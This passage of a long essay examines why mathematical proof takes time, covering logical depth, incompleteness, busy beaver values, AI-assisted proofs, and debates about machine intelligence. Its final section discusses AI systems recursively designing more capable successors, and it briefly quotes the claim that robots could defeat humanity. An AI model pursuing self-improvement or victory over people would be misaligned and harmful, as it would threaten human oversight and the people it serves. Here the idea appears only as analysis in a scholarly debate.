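Dean and Naibo updated the argument partly because modern AI systems run on chips that do many multiplications at once, which might seem to avoid such bounds. They answer that a chip's design fixes how many operations it can do at once. Doing a thousand at a time would at best reduce 10³⁰⁸ steps to 10³⁰⁵, and the number of steps would still grow in the same way.

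### Little information and a great deal of work

These results show that deciding what follows from the axioms can take an enormous number of steps, but they don't explain how that fits with the logical empiricists' point that the axioms already contain everything. The physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett devised a measure that helps explain this. He wanted to identify what a living thing or a planet has that a random string of digits lacks, and he summarizes his answer in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012).

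Information content, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is the wrong measure for his purpose. The results of a million coin tosses have a very high information content, because nothing much shorter than a full list will reproduce them. But that list is quick to print and has no organisation. The first trillion digits of π have a low information content, because a short program produces them, but that program has to run for a long time.

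Bennett therefore proposed to measure the amount of computation needed to get from a nearly shortest description to the object itself. He calls this logical depth. If we treat the shortest program for an object as the most plausible explanation of where the object came from, the program's running time is the number of steps in its most plausible history. The running time of that one program is an unreliable guide, since a program a few bits longer might be much faster. His definition allows for this by using two numbers:

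an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits.

In other words, any explanation in which the object appeared quickly contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions. A program that already contains the digits of π will print them quickly, but a much shorter program could compute the same digits.

Bennett also proved a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He illustrates this with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. If you add one bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria, because copying a deep object is easy. Making a deep object from scratch takes time, so without the first bacterium no quick process will produce any, even though the laws of thermodynamics would allow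 it.

The theoremhood problem is an extreme example. A table could list every string of up to 100 symbols in a 50-symbol language and mark whether each is a theorem. It would have about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ entries, and no algorithm can work out all such tables from the axioms alone. Someone might know how many of the entries are theorems without knowing which ones. That number can't exceed the number of entries, so writing it down takes at most 565 binary digits.

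With that number she can complete the whole table. She starts the listing machine, records each different theorem of up to 100 symbols that it prints, and stops the machine when her list reaches that number. The list then contains every theorem of up to 100 symbols, so any other string within that length is not a theorem.

The toy system with strokes is small enough to try this on. It has six theorems of up to 10 symbols: one of 6 symbols, two of 8 and three of 10. Someone who knew only that there were six could run the machine until it had printed six different ones. She would then know that I+I=III, which has 7 symbols and is not among them, has no proof. Counting the strokes would show this faster, but in a system like ZFC no quick test of that kind works for every statement.

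The table for 100 symbols therefore contains very little information for its size. Reproducing it takes at most 565 bits for the number of theorems, plus a fixed amount for the axioms, the rules and the instructions for running the machine. The table for 200 symbols has about 6 × 10³³⁹ entries, but the number of theorems takes only 1,129 bits.

The machine has to run until it finds the last theorem on the list, the one whose shortest proof is longest. This running time grows faster than any computable function of the length of the statements. If such a function limited it, we could run the machine for that long and decide theoremhood without knowing the number of theorems, which is impossible. Like the theorem of Fischer and Rabin, this is a result about growth, so it gives no figure for 100 symbols in particular. A program that contained the finished table would be much faster, but it would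 need around 10¹⁷⁰ bits instead of little more than 565. Bennett counts the corresponding table for the halting problem among his deep objects.

He also discusses Chaitin's omega, which plays the same role as the number of theorems. Omega is the probability that a program chosen by tossing coins will eventually stop. It is enough to answer questions about halting, and it is exponentially more compact than the table of answers. But getting an answer out of it takes so long that omega counts as shallow, and it looks just like the result of coin tosses.

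This largely explains why mathematicians have to wait even though they need no data. A physicist's wait can end when a measurement arrives. If a mathematician received the number of theorems on her first day, she would have all the information in the table, given the axioms. But she would still have to run the machine for a time that no computable function of the length can bound. The logical empiricists overlooked that someone can have all the information and still have a great deal of work left.

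She would have her answers at once if somebody gave her the finished table. But by the slow growth law, whoever made the table from something shallow must have either done a very long computation or been very lucky. In that sense no reasoner can skip the work, although one reasoner can benefit from another's work. Bennett calls an object wise if it is deep and would make many other deep objects quick to produce, and the table of theorems would be an example. A library of proved lemmas does the same on a small scale, which is one reason students can learn in a term what took mathematicians centuries to find.

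Logical depth is less informative about single theorems. The answer to whether Goldbach's conjecture is provable is one bit, so a coin toss has an even chance of getting it right. The slow growth law matters only when there are too many possible answers to guess the right one. A written proof is longer and could be deep, but Bennett warns that no one can prove that a shallow object is shallow, and that proving a deep object is deep takes exponential effort. Nobody can therefore use his measure to determine how many steps proving Fermat's Last Theorem required.

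### Whether mathematicians ask easier questions

All of these results are about the worst case. For instance, *Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (Rybalov, 2007) explicitly states Fischer and Rabin's bound as one on worst-case complexity. The questions that mathematicians work on could all belong to a much easier class.

Logicians know of many such classes. Fürer (1982), in *The complexity of presburger arithmetic with bounded quantifier alternation depth*, studied Presburger statements that switch only a limited number of times between "for every" and "there is". "For every x there is a y" has one switch, and "for every x there is a y such that for every z" has two. Fürer found that the complexity is then one exponential lower. If we take that to mean 2^(cn) in place of 2^(2^(cn)), the illustrative figure for 100 symbols falls from about 10³⁰⁸ steps to 1,024. People rarely state conjectures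 with many switches. The twin prime conjecture has one, since it asserts that for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. (It can't be stated in Presburger arithmetic, so Fürer's result doesn't apply to it directly.)

The theorems with very long proofs may also interest no one. Calude and Staiger describe a 1976 result by the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis, who showed how to construct infinite sets of "trivially true" theorems that need proofs as long as those of the hardest theorems in the same formal system. Someone working outside the system can recognise the members of such a set with a fairly simple test. The existence of theorems with very long proofs is therefore weak evidence that the theorems mathematicians care about have such proofs.

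Dean and Naibo's reply to this objection is partly historical. Some famous questions have stayed open for centuries, which is hard to explain if the questions people choose are easy. They also examined three problems that computers had helped to settle, in 1996, 2016 and 2024. In their view, each was much less significant than the famous open problems, and the computer succeeded by brute force, generating and testing huge numbers of candidates. In 2024 they knew of no high-profile open question whose resolution could reasonably be credited to a computer. Computers have since proved far more than those three results, so this part of the reply is out of date.

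The rest of their reply is about logical form. All three problems came down to showing that something exists, such as a proof from given axioms or a set with certain properties. If such a claim is true and one can test each candidate, a search will eventually confirm it. Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, is about every even number, so one counterexample would refute it, but checking even numbers one by one could never prove it. Dean and Naibo suggest that a statement's logical form gives at least a first indication of how hard it is to settle.

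This seems to me the weaker part of their case.

Fermat's Last Theorem is also a claim about every case, and Wiles proved it. A proof is a finite object, so one can settle even a claim about all numbers by searching for a proof and finding one. Dean and Naibo concede this, but reply that such proofs have usually needed new concepts or ideas from distant parts of mathematics, which the automated methods they examined did not supply.

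It is also hard to say whether the questions mathematicians choose tend to be easier or harder than most. Mathematicians prefer problems on which they hope to make progress, which should favour easier ones, but the problems that become famous have resisted the first attempts, so they should tend to be harder. Settling this would require a theory of what Dean and Naibo call natural case complexity, which would give more weight to the statements that people are likely to formulate and find important. Rabin drew attention to the problem in 1974, but fifty years later Dean and Naibo knew of no general attempt to address it.

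## The view that mathematics does have inputs

Some mathematicians and philosophers think that mathematics, like physics, needs new inputs, which would make the delay less puzzling. They point out that the usual axioms leave some questions open, so mathematicians sometimes need new axioms. Mathematicians also have to choose which concepts to define and which statements to try to prove, and the axioms don't determine those choices. If new axioms and concepts become available over time, as data do, then mathematicians wait for much the same reason as physicists.

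### Questions that the axioms leave open

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that such questions exist, and a short argument about programs shows why. Let T be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to describe how a program runs. Write a program M that lists T's theorems one after another and stops if it ever finds the statement "M never stops". (Programmers have a standard trick for letting a program refer to its own text.)

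Suppose that T proves this statement. M then finds the proof and stops. T can also prove that M stops, from the record of M's run, so T is inconsistent, contrary to what we assumed. So T has no proof that M never stops. M therefore never finds one and runs forever, so the statement is true. T can't refute the statement either, unless T proves that some program stops when that program actually runs forever. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, a page from an online project on very small programs, gives an argument of this form. Gödel, whose 1931 proof came before computers, numbered formulas and proofs so that arithmetic could describe them, then constructed a statement that is true exactly when it has no proof.

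People commonly take the theorem to rule out a mathematical "theory of everything" (Wolchover, 2026, *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*). But a mathematician might reply that nobody would ever have asked about M.

Goodstein's theorem is harder to dismiss. It states that a certain kind of sequence reaches 0 from every starting whole number. The first step writes the number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, then changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step does the same with 3 and 4, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the numbers become enormous, and the number of steps needed to reach 0 is about 121 million digits long. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers with addition and multiplication, cannot prove the theorem. Set theory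 can prove it, so someone who had only Peano arithmetic would be missing an input. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) uses the theorem to illustrate how a stronger system settles what a weaker one leaves open.

ZFC also has gaps, the most famous of which is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor showed that the real numbers cannot be paired off with the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on), so there are more real numbers, although both sets are infinite. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel proved that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. As the set theorist William Chan explains in *Which infinity is bigger?*, the generally accepted rules of mathematics do not determine an answer. Reasoning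 faster from ZFC would not settle the question, because there is no proof to find in either direction.

### Busy beaver values beyond ZFC

ZFC leaves open some questions about what a specific machine does, as well as questions about infinite sets, which are remote from anything people can calculate. Researchers have worked out how small such machines can be.

The machines are Turing machines, which read and write the symbols 0 and 1 on an endless tape, one square at a time. A machine with n states has a table that specifies, for each state and each symbol it may read, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or else to stop. This is a table for two states, A and B:

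| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1 and stop |

This machine stops at its sixth step when started in state A on a tape of zeros. There are 6,561 possible tables for two states. Some give machines that never stop, and the rest give machines that stop by their sixth step.

The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine started on zeros takes before stopping, ignoring machines that never stop. Lacerda's version measured a program's output instead. BB(2) is 6, and Pascal Michel's survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) gives BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. Michel hoped that someone would prove BB(5) = 47,176,870. Researchers have since proved it, and the proof-checking program Rocq has verified the proof, but nobody knows BB(6).

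If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215), or of BB(n) for any larger n. *Logical independence*, a BusyBeaverWiki page kept by the people who work on these problems, lists 215 as the smallest number of states for which anyone has proved this. Vladimir Reshetnikov set the record on 21 October 2026, with a proof file for Rocq. Since BB(5) is settled, the smallest number of states for which ZFC cannot prove the value is between 6 and 215.

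The proof uses a 215-state machine that works through all possible proofs in set theory and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs forever. Now suppose that ZFC proved that BB(215) is some number b. It could also prove, by following the machine for b steps, that the machine has not stopped by then. A 215-state machine that is still running after BB(215) steps never stops, so ZFC would have proved that no proof of 0 = 1 exists and hence that set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. (The machine searches proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the two systems prove exactly the same machines to run forever.)

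The first machine of this kind, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910 states and relied on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The smallest known machine had 432 states in August 2025, and four new records in October 2026 reduced that to 215. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021), by Tristan Stérin and Damien Woods, reports Aaronson's conjecture that ZFC cannot prove the busy beaver value for 20 states, and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it for 10.

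A single busy beaver value would be a very powerful axiom. It could settle mathematical questions much as a measurement settles a dispute between theories, although no instrument could supply it. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson announced that Yedidia had built a 4,888-state machine that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample, so knowing BB(4,888) would settle the conjecture in principle. BusyBeaverWiki notes that Peano arithmetic with the true value of BB(215) added as an axiom can prove that set theory is consistent, which set theory can't prove about itself.

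### Accepting an axiom for its fruits

If new axioms are to serve as data, mathematicians need some reason other than a proof to believe them. In *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), Gödel suggested that some new axioms might be as compelling as the old ones to anyone who understood the concept of a set well enough. He added that an axiom could also be accepted because of its consequences. It might make known theorems much easier to prove, or supply methods that solve whole families of open problems. If it did this well enough, he argued, mathematicians would have to accept it at least in the sense that physicists accept a well-established theory.

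An axiom can also fail such a test. If a proposed axiom implied that the Goodstein sequence starting from 3 never reaches 0, writing out the sequence's six terms (3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0) would refute it. The comparison with physics is therefore literal, since a mathematician can adopt an axiom that a calculation later refutes.

Gödel's hope has partly come true. Large cardinal axioms, which state that extremely large infinite sets exist, settle many questions about sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open. But they don't settle the continuum hypothesis, the case Gödel had in mind. Hugh Woodin, a leader in the search for axioms that would, argued around 2000 that the hypothesis is false and later developed a proposal on which it is true. Barkeshli and colleagues mention his and Gödel's search for the "right" axioms and say it is too early to tell whether mathematicians will ever agree on one system.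 Chan instead uses the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice. Infinite sizes then need not fall into a single line, and he arranges them on a two-dimensional map. If axioms are judged by their fruitfulness, people with different aims may therefore favor incompatible ones.

A more basic difficulty with explaining the mathematician's wait this way is that the fruits of an axiom are its consequences, which mathematicians find by deduction. Anyone can write down a candidate axiom in a minute, but finding out what it proves takes years, so most of the delay again comes from deduction.

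### Chaitin's theorem and what it shows about axioms

Gregory Chaitin argued in the 1970s that incompleteness is a matter of information. His theorem concerns information content, which for a formal system is the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. Let T be a consistent system with enough arithmetic. Then

there is a number L, not much larger than the information content of T, such that T cannot prove of any particular string that its information content is greater than L.

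Suppose a program needs 10,000 bits to list T's theorems and pick out statements of the form "string x has an information content greater than N". If N is 10,100, writing it down takes only 14 more bits. The program runs until it finds the first proof of such a statement, then prints x. If it ever does, a program of about 10,014 bits has produced a string that T has proved no program of 10,100 bits or fewer can produce. T can also prove that the program prints x, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore never proves such a statement.

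Yet the statement is true of almost all long strings. There are 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ strings of 20,000 bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰'¹⁰¹ programs of at most 10,100 bits, so all but a tiny proportion of the strings have an information content above 10,100 bits. T can prove that many such strings exist, but it can't prove that any particular string is one of them.

Chaitin concluded that mathematicians who want more theorems have to add more information to their axioms, because they cannot derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. He thought they should be more willing to adopt axioms that are not self-evident if those axioms explain enough, as physicists do with new laws.

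The image of weights is misleading, as the logician Torkel Franzén argued in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). A system with very little information can have theorems with a great deal of it. The toy system with strokes proves an equation for blocks of every length. If someone chooses a length by writing down a million random digits, the equation will contain more than three million bits of information, all but a few of which come from the choice of equation. The statement T can't prove is about information content. An unprovable statement also doesn't need to contain much more information than the axioms. "ZFC is consistent" takes little more information to write out than the axioms of ZFC.

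Panu Raatikainen objected in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) that L doesn't measure how much a system can prove, because it depends on the programming language used to measure information and on arbitrary details of how the system is encoded. A system's information content is no better as a measure of its strength. If the toy system were given an extra axiom recording the results of a billion coin tosses, it would contain far more information than ZFC but prove almost nothing of interest.

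Coin tosses also provide a literal test of whether axioms can act like data. Suppose someone tosses a coin 20,000 times, records the result as a string x, and adds to the theory T the axiom "x has an information content greater than 10,100 bits". The chance that this axiom is false is below 1 in 2⁹⁸⁹⁹, and T could not have proved it. So a physical process can supply a new mathematical truth in an afternoon, with a smaller chance of error than experiments in physics have.

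Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues showed in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2014) that such axioms are nearly useless for proving anything else. Suppose that the axiom would let T prove a statement S for more than 2¹⁰'¹⁰¹ of the strings that the coin might produce. T can prove that too few short programs exist to produce all of those strings, so at least one of the strings has a high information content. S follows whichever string that is, so T could prove S without any coin tosses.

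Chaitin is right that some axioms add something that cannot be deduced from the old ones. But the amount of information in an axiom is not what makes it valuable. An axiom stating the true value of BB(215) would be valuable because it condenses the results of an immense amount of computation, as Bennett argued about omega.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a problem needs a new axiom or only more work. Chaitin's *Thoughts on the Riemann hypothesis* (2003) discussed adding that hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to the axioms of mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it as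 correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the proof depends only on three standard axioms. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but nobody strengthened it for this problem. The problem therefore needed no new axiom, although someone might reasonably have suspected that it did during the 167 years it was open.

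The same goes for every theorem that anyone has proved from the usual axioms. Settling the continuum hypothesis would require a new axiom, but proving Fermat's Last Theorem did not. Independence can explain why some questions stay open, but not why these theorems took so long to prove.

### Choosing what to define and what to prove

Mathematicians also have to decide what to think about, and they can't get that from a list of axioms. Imre Lakatos made this the subject of *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom and first published in 1963–64. The class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), the claim that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

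The teacher presents a proof that involves removing a face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. A student then brings up a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Another counterexample, a solid shaped like a picture frame, gives 0. Some students want to redefine "polyhedron" so that these objects don't count. A better response is to find the step of the proof that fails. The surface of the hollow cube comes in two separate pieces, and the frame has a hole through it, so neither can be stretched flat after losing a face. The class ends up with a theorem about surfaces that can be stretched flat this way, and a concept that nobody had when the discussion began.

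On Lakatos's account, mathematicians revise their definitions and conjectures in response to failed proofs and counterexamples. He called mathematics "quasi-empirical" for this reason, and a counterexample does surprise a mathematician much as an unexpected measurement surprises a physicist. But the mathematician finds the counterexample by thinking, and anyone who could imagine a cube could have thought of the hollow cube.

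There are also so many provable statements that some kind of choice is unavoidable. Barkeshli and colleagues picture them all as a network built up from the axioms, and give what they call a silly example of how it grows. If k statements are joined in pairs with "and", then the results are joined in pairs, and so on, the number of statements at each stage is k, k², k⁴, k⁸, ignoring small factors. Ten statements yield about 10³² after five rounds. These are all true if the original ten are, but none is worth knowing. Human mathematics makes up only a small part of the network.

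Definitions make proofs short enough for mathematicians to work with. The three authors report that the longest proof in Lean's main library grows from about 600 lines to 10¹⁰⁴ when written out using only the language's basic terms. They also point out that every new definition or lemma shortens some proofs but adds options at each step of every search, so having too many makes proofs hard to find again.

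Daniel Litt's essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (2026), named after Borges's story about a library of all possible books, imagines a library of proofs generated by superintelligent AIs and considers what would be left for mathematicians to do. Litt is optimistic about their future. A visitor to such a library would not need to prove anything, but she would still have to choose what to read and then understand it. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. According to ENTER.CO, Litt said that no human yet understands the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of its arguments.

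### Whether the choice needs anything from outside

A defender of the original puzzle can accept all this and still deny that mathematics has inputs. A definition is an abbreviation. Anyone can replace the new word with what it stands for, so it adds no theorems to those we could already state and prove. The listing machine would eventually reach every theorem without defining or conjecturing anything. Good concepts shorten the search, but finding them is itself a search through material that the axioms already determine.

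Barkeshli and colleagues give a rough estimate of how long that search takes, which they call a plausible speculation. To find a useful abbreviation of size c in a body of mathematics of size N takes time of the order of

N × bᶜ,

where b is the effective number of options at each step of building it. With b = 2 and a million statements to compare against, an abbreviation of size 20 takes about 10¹² steps, and one of size 40 about 10¹⁸. If this is roughly right, large new concepts are rare and late because they are expensive to compute, and no reasoner has to wait for them to arrive from anywhere.

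Conjectures can also come from computation. One method uses invalid rules of inference that often lead to true statements, such as guessing "if B then A" from "if A then B". Another looks for a property that all known examples share. The program Minimo started from the axioms of arithmetic and learned only from its own results. One part proposed conjectures and another tried to prove them, and the difficulty of the proofs was used to train the first part to propose conjectures that were hard but still provable. Minimo's results have so far been limited to elementary topics. Barkeshli and colleagues say that most such programs began with very little mathematical knowledge and that all of them discovered significant concepts, but they know of no program that keeps making interesting discoveries for as long as it runs.

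A more recent system comes closer to research. iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge on six-state Turing machines for which no one knows whether they ever stop. Algorithms looked for repeating patterns in simulated runs, the language model Gemini turned the patterns into conjectures about compact rules, and the system then proved the rules in Lean. It found rules for 11 machines that had no documented analysis. Each rule covers many steps of a run at once, but none has settled whether its machine ever stops. The system generated its own data by simulating the machines, but its builders partly chose where it looked, because they aimed it at one kind of pattern, similar to those in the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about repeated arithmetic.

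Barkeshli and colleagues hope that the network of provable statements has some structure that marks out the theorems worth finding. For example, these might be short statements whose shortest proofs are very long. But they admit that there may be no such structure. In that case mathematics would be more like art or engineering, shaped by what people find interesting and useful, and an AI would have to understand us before it could discover mathematics as we know it, perhaps by developing in our physical world. Hilbert's example of the three-body problem is consistent with this view, since nobody would have singled it out without planets to observe.

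If mathematics depends on outside judgments about what is interesting, then it does have an input, but that input affects which theorems count as discoveries, not how long they take to prove. Fermat had chosen his problem by 1637, and for the next three and a half centuries nobody needed to be told that it was interesting. Mathematicians still had to work out for themselves the concepts that Wiles eventually used.

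## The dispute over what these limits mean for intelligence

The theorems of Gödel, Church and Turing limit any reasoner that an algorithm could imitate. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose concluded that no algorithm could imitate human reasoning. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that greater intelligence will help machines less than people expect, because the difficulty of hard problems grows steeply. Their critics accept that the limits are real, but think we can infer almost nothing from them about how far a mind could surpass ours.

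### Seeing what a machine cannot prove

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, wrote that Gödel's theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false", mechanism being the view that minds are machines. He argues that any machine is a concrete version of a formal system, so whatever it can produce as true is a theorem of that system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that in effect means "the system cannot prove this formula". The machine can't produce this formula as true, but we can see that it is. Lucas concludes that no machine is a complete model of a mind.

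The statement "M never stops" from the previous section is an example. M is the program that searches the theorems of a formal system T for that statement. If T is consistent, a machine that produces exactly T's theorems never produces this statement, but a person who has followed the argument will assert it.

If Lucas is right, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. Penrose defended a version of the argument in two books and suggested that quantum processes in the brain allow people to do what no algorithm can. If the argument is right, human mathematicians also escape the result that no computable function limits how long a reasoner needs to recognise theorems, because its proof assumes that an algorithm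 could imitate the reasoner. That would not make anyone quick, though, since people took over 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem with whatever abilities they have.

Most scholars reject the argument, usually by questioning how the person knows that M never stops. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if T were inconsistent, M would find "M never stops" among its theorems and stop. The person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if she knows that T is consistent. Otherwise, she can prove only that if T is consistent, M never stops, and T can prove this too.

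Sometimes people do have good grounds for this. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so anyone who trusts set theory can recognise truths that Peano arithmetic can't prove. But a computer that works from set theory can print the same proofs. To show that no machine matches him, Lucas would have to consider a system that produces everything he himself can establish. He would need to know which system that is, to write down its formula, and he would need to know that it is consistent. Careful people have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him they were contradictory.

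Lucas limits his claim to consistent machines, and he foresaw the question of whether people are consistent. He replied that when people contradict themselves, they have made a mistake, which they correct once they notice it. That is often true, but a program can also withdraw an axiom when it finds a contradiction. Neither people nor programs can know that they have no mistakes left just because they can correct the ones they find.

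*Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Lucas's argument, lists among the argument's premises that minds have no limit on their abilities. Nobody has shown this. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the journal that had published Lucas, objected to settling the matter by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The same trick works on Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". He contradicts himself if he asserts it, while the rest of us can see that it is true, but it doesn't follow that we have a different kind of mind from his.

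### Hard problems and small gains

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam disputes Vernor Vinge's idea that a mind more intelligent than ours would design a still more intelligent one in less time, and so on ever faster. He argues that the work in most interesting problems grows much faster than the size of the problem, not that people can do something a machine can't. For example, simulating a molecule exactly is so hard beyond a few electrons that no one bothers. Even the fastest approximate methods take N² steps for a molecule of size N, so doubling the size quadruples the work.

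Suppose that designing a mind is also an N² problem, and that a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. In the original version of his essay, Naam wrote that this AI could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, points out that this makes no sense, because the AI could easily copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor. Naam had mistakenly divided by √2, which gives about 0.7, instead of multiplying, which gives about 1.4. In his updated version, the new AI is 40% more intelligent than its designer, and the one after that is another 19% more intelligent. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

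We can recover these figures by setting the team's ability at 1 and giving every designer the same amount of time. If building a mind of ability x takes work proportional to x², and the team could build a mind of ability 2, then a designer of ability a can build a mind of ability

2√a.

The AI of ability 2 builds one of ability 2.83, which builds one of 3.36, which builds one of 3.67. The abilities keep getting closer to 4 but never exceed it.

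Naam concludes that this is "Not a takeoff", but a mind of ability 4 would be four times as able as the entire team that started the process, which is hardly reassuring. He adds that the first AI more intelligent than a human won't come close to matching everyone who contributed to it, but by the same formula, a mind a tenth as able as the team would also climb towards 4.

The ceiling also depends on giving every designer the same amount of time. A mind of ability 4 that works four times as long can build a mind of ability 8, which can build one of ability 16 in eight times the original period. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last. So if designing minds is an N² problem, Naam is right that progress won't accelerate, but it doesn't have to stop.

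His other example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. He observes that this loop has not led to runaway growth and that the time for each doubling has stayed roughly constant. This supports him against Vinge but fits his quadratic case badly, because with fixed resources each doubling should have taken longer than the last. Chip designers could keep adding people and machines to offset that slowdown, but anyone designing minds could do the same.

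*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Myhrvold, who notes that theorists have proved some mathematical problems so complicated that they will always be challenging or even impossible for computers. He says that, at least for now, people who can push forward the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work". He also mentions chess and Go as the most impressive successes of AI so far. Branwen replies that these examples refute Myhrvold, because Go is also hard in the technical sense and computers play it far better than people do.

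The comparison with Go needs some care because the result that Go is hard applies to boards of unlimited size, while people play on a board of fixed size. But mathematicians don't need to settle statements of every possible length either.

If an algorithm could imitate a person, then a problem that is hard for every algorithm is no easier for that person. Scott Aaronson made this point about P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems whose answers are easy to check, no feasible algorithm finds the answers. In a survey that Branwen quotes, Aaronson says that the conjecture, if true, would limit all classical digital computation and might plausibly limit human brains just as much, so we could learn nothing from it about the differences between humans and machines. He adds that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, since they would only need imperfect methods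 that are better than the ones evolution gave us.

Myhrvold could still be right that people will have mathematical work to do, because open questions will never run out. But he needs a further reason to think that people rather than machines will do it.

### The sceptics' argument in steps

Branwen thinks that arguments like Naam's leave a lot unsaid, and fills in the gaps. In shortened form, the argument runs:

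1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve, including theorem proving, belong to hard classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference.
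7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Branwen considers each of the first five questionable or false, and also doubts the seventh.

The trouble with the first two is that a problem is usually classed as hard because of what it takes to get the exact answer in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and nobody knows a feasible algorithm that always finds it. Yet people have found the shortest trip through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a trip through 1,904,711 cities worldwide that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can often settle for an approximate answer, use a method that occasionally fails, or change the task into an easier one.

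Approximate solutions are less useful in mathematics than in logistics. A route that is 0.05% too long is almost as good as the best one, but a proof with one false step in two thousand is invalid. Mathematicians can still use quite unreliable methods to look for a proof, because checking will expose a bad one. They also often change the problem, for example by proving a weaker statement first.

Branwen disputes the third premise, saying that complexity classes deliberately leave out constant factors, the differences in speed that come from better hardware or better-written programs. The same bound can apply to two reasoners even when one is thousands of times faster. An agent can also acquire more computers, and we have not reached any limit on how much computing can be done on Earth or off it.

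Extra speed, however, helps little in a search that grows exponentially. If each step of a proof allows ten legal choices, a searcher who can examine 10¹² sequences of choices can cover every proof of up to about 12 steps, and a searcher a thousand times faster can cover only those of up to about 15. If greater intelligence offered nothing but speed, the sceptics would be nearly right.

Now suppose that a third searcher is no faster than the first but can tell, at each step, which two of the ten choices are worth trying. By trying the same number of sequences, 10¹², she can search to almost 40 steps. Her search still grows exponentially, which is consistent with the theorems, but she can find proofs more than three times as long. Much therefore depends on how good a reasoner's judgement about the next step can become. The worst-case theorems guarantee only that for some statements no such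 judgement will be good enough.

Branwen answers the fourth and fifth premises by arguing that small advantages can win outright and can also accumulate. The best chess program in 2016 was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

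A long proof can magnify a modest difference in judgement in the same way. If a proof requires 100 good choices in a row, someone who chooses well 90% of the time will complete it about once in 38,000 attempts, while someone who chooses well 99% of the time will complete it more than once in three. The actual gap is smaller, because mathematicians can go back and try another route.

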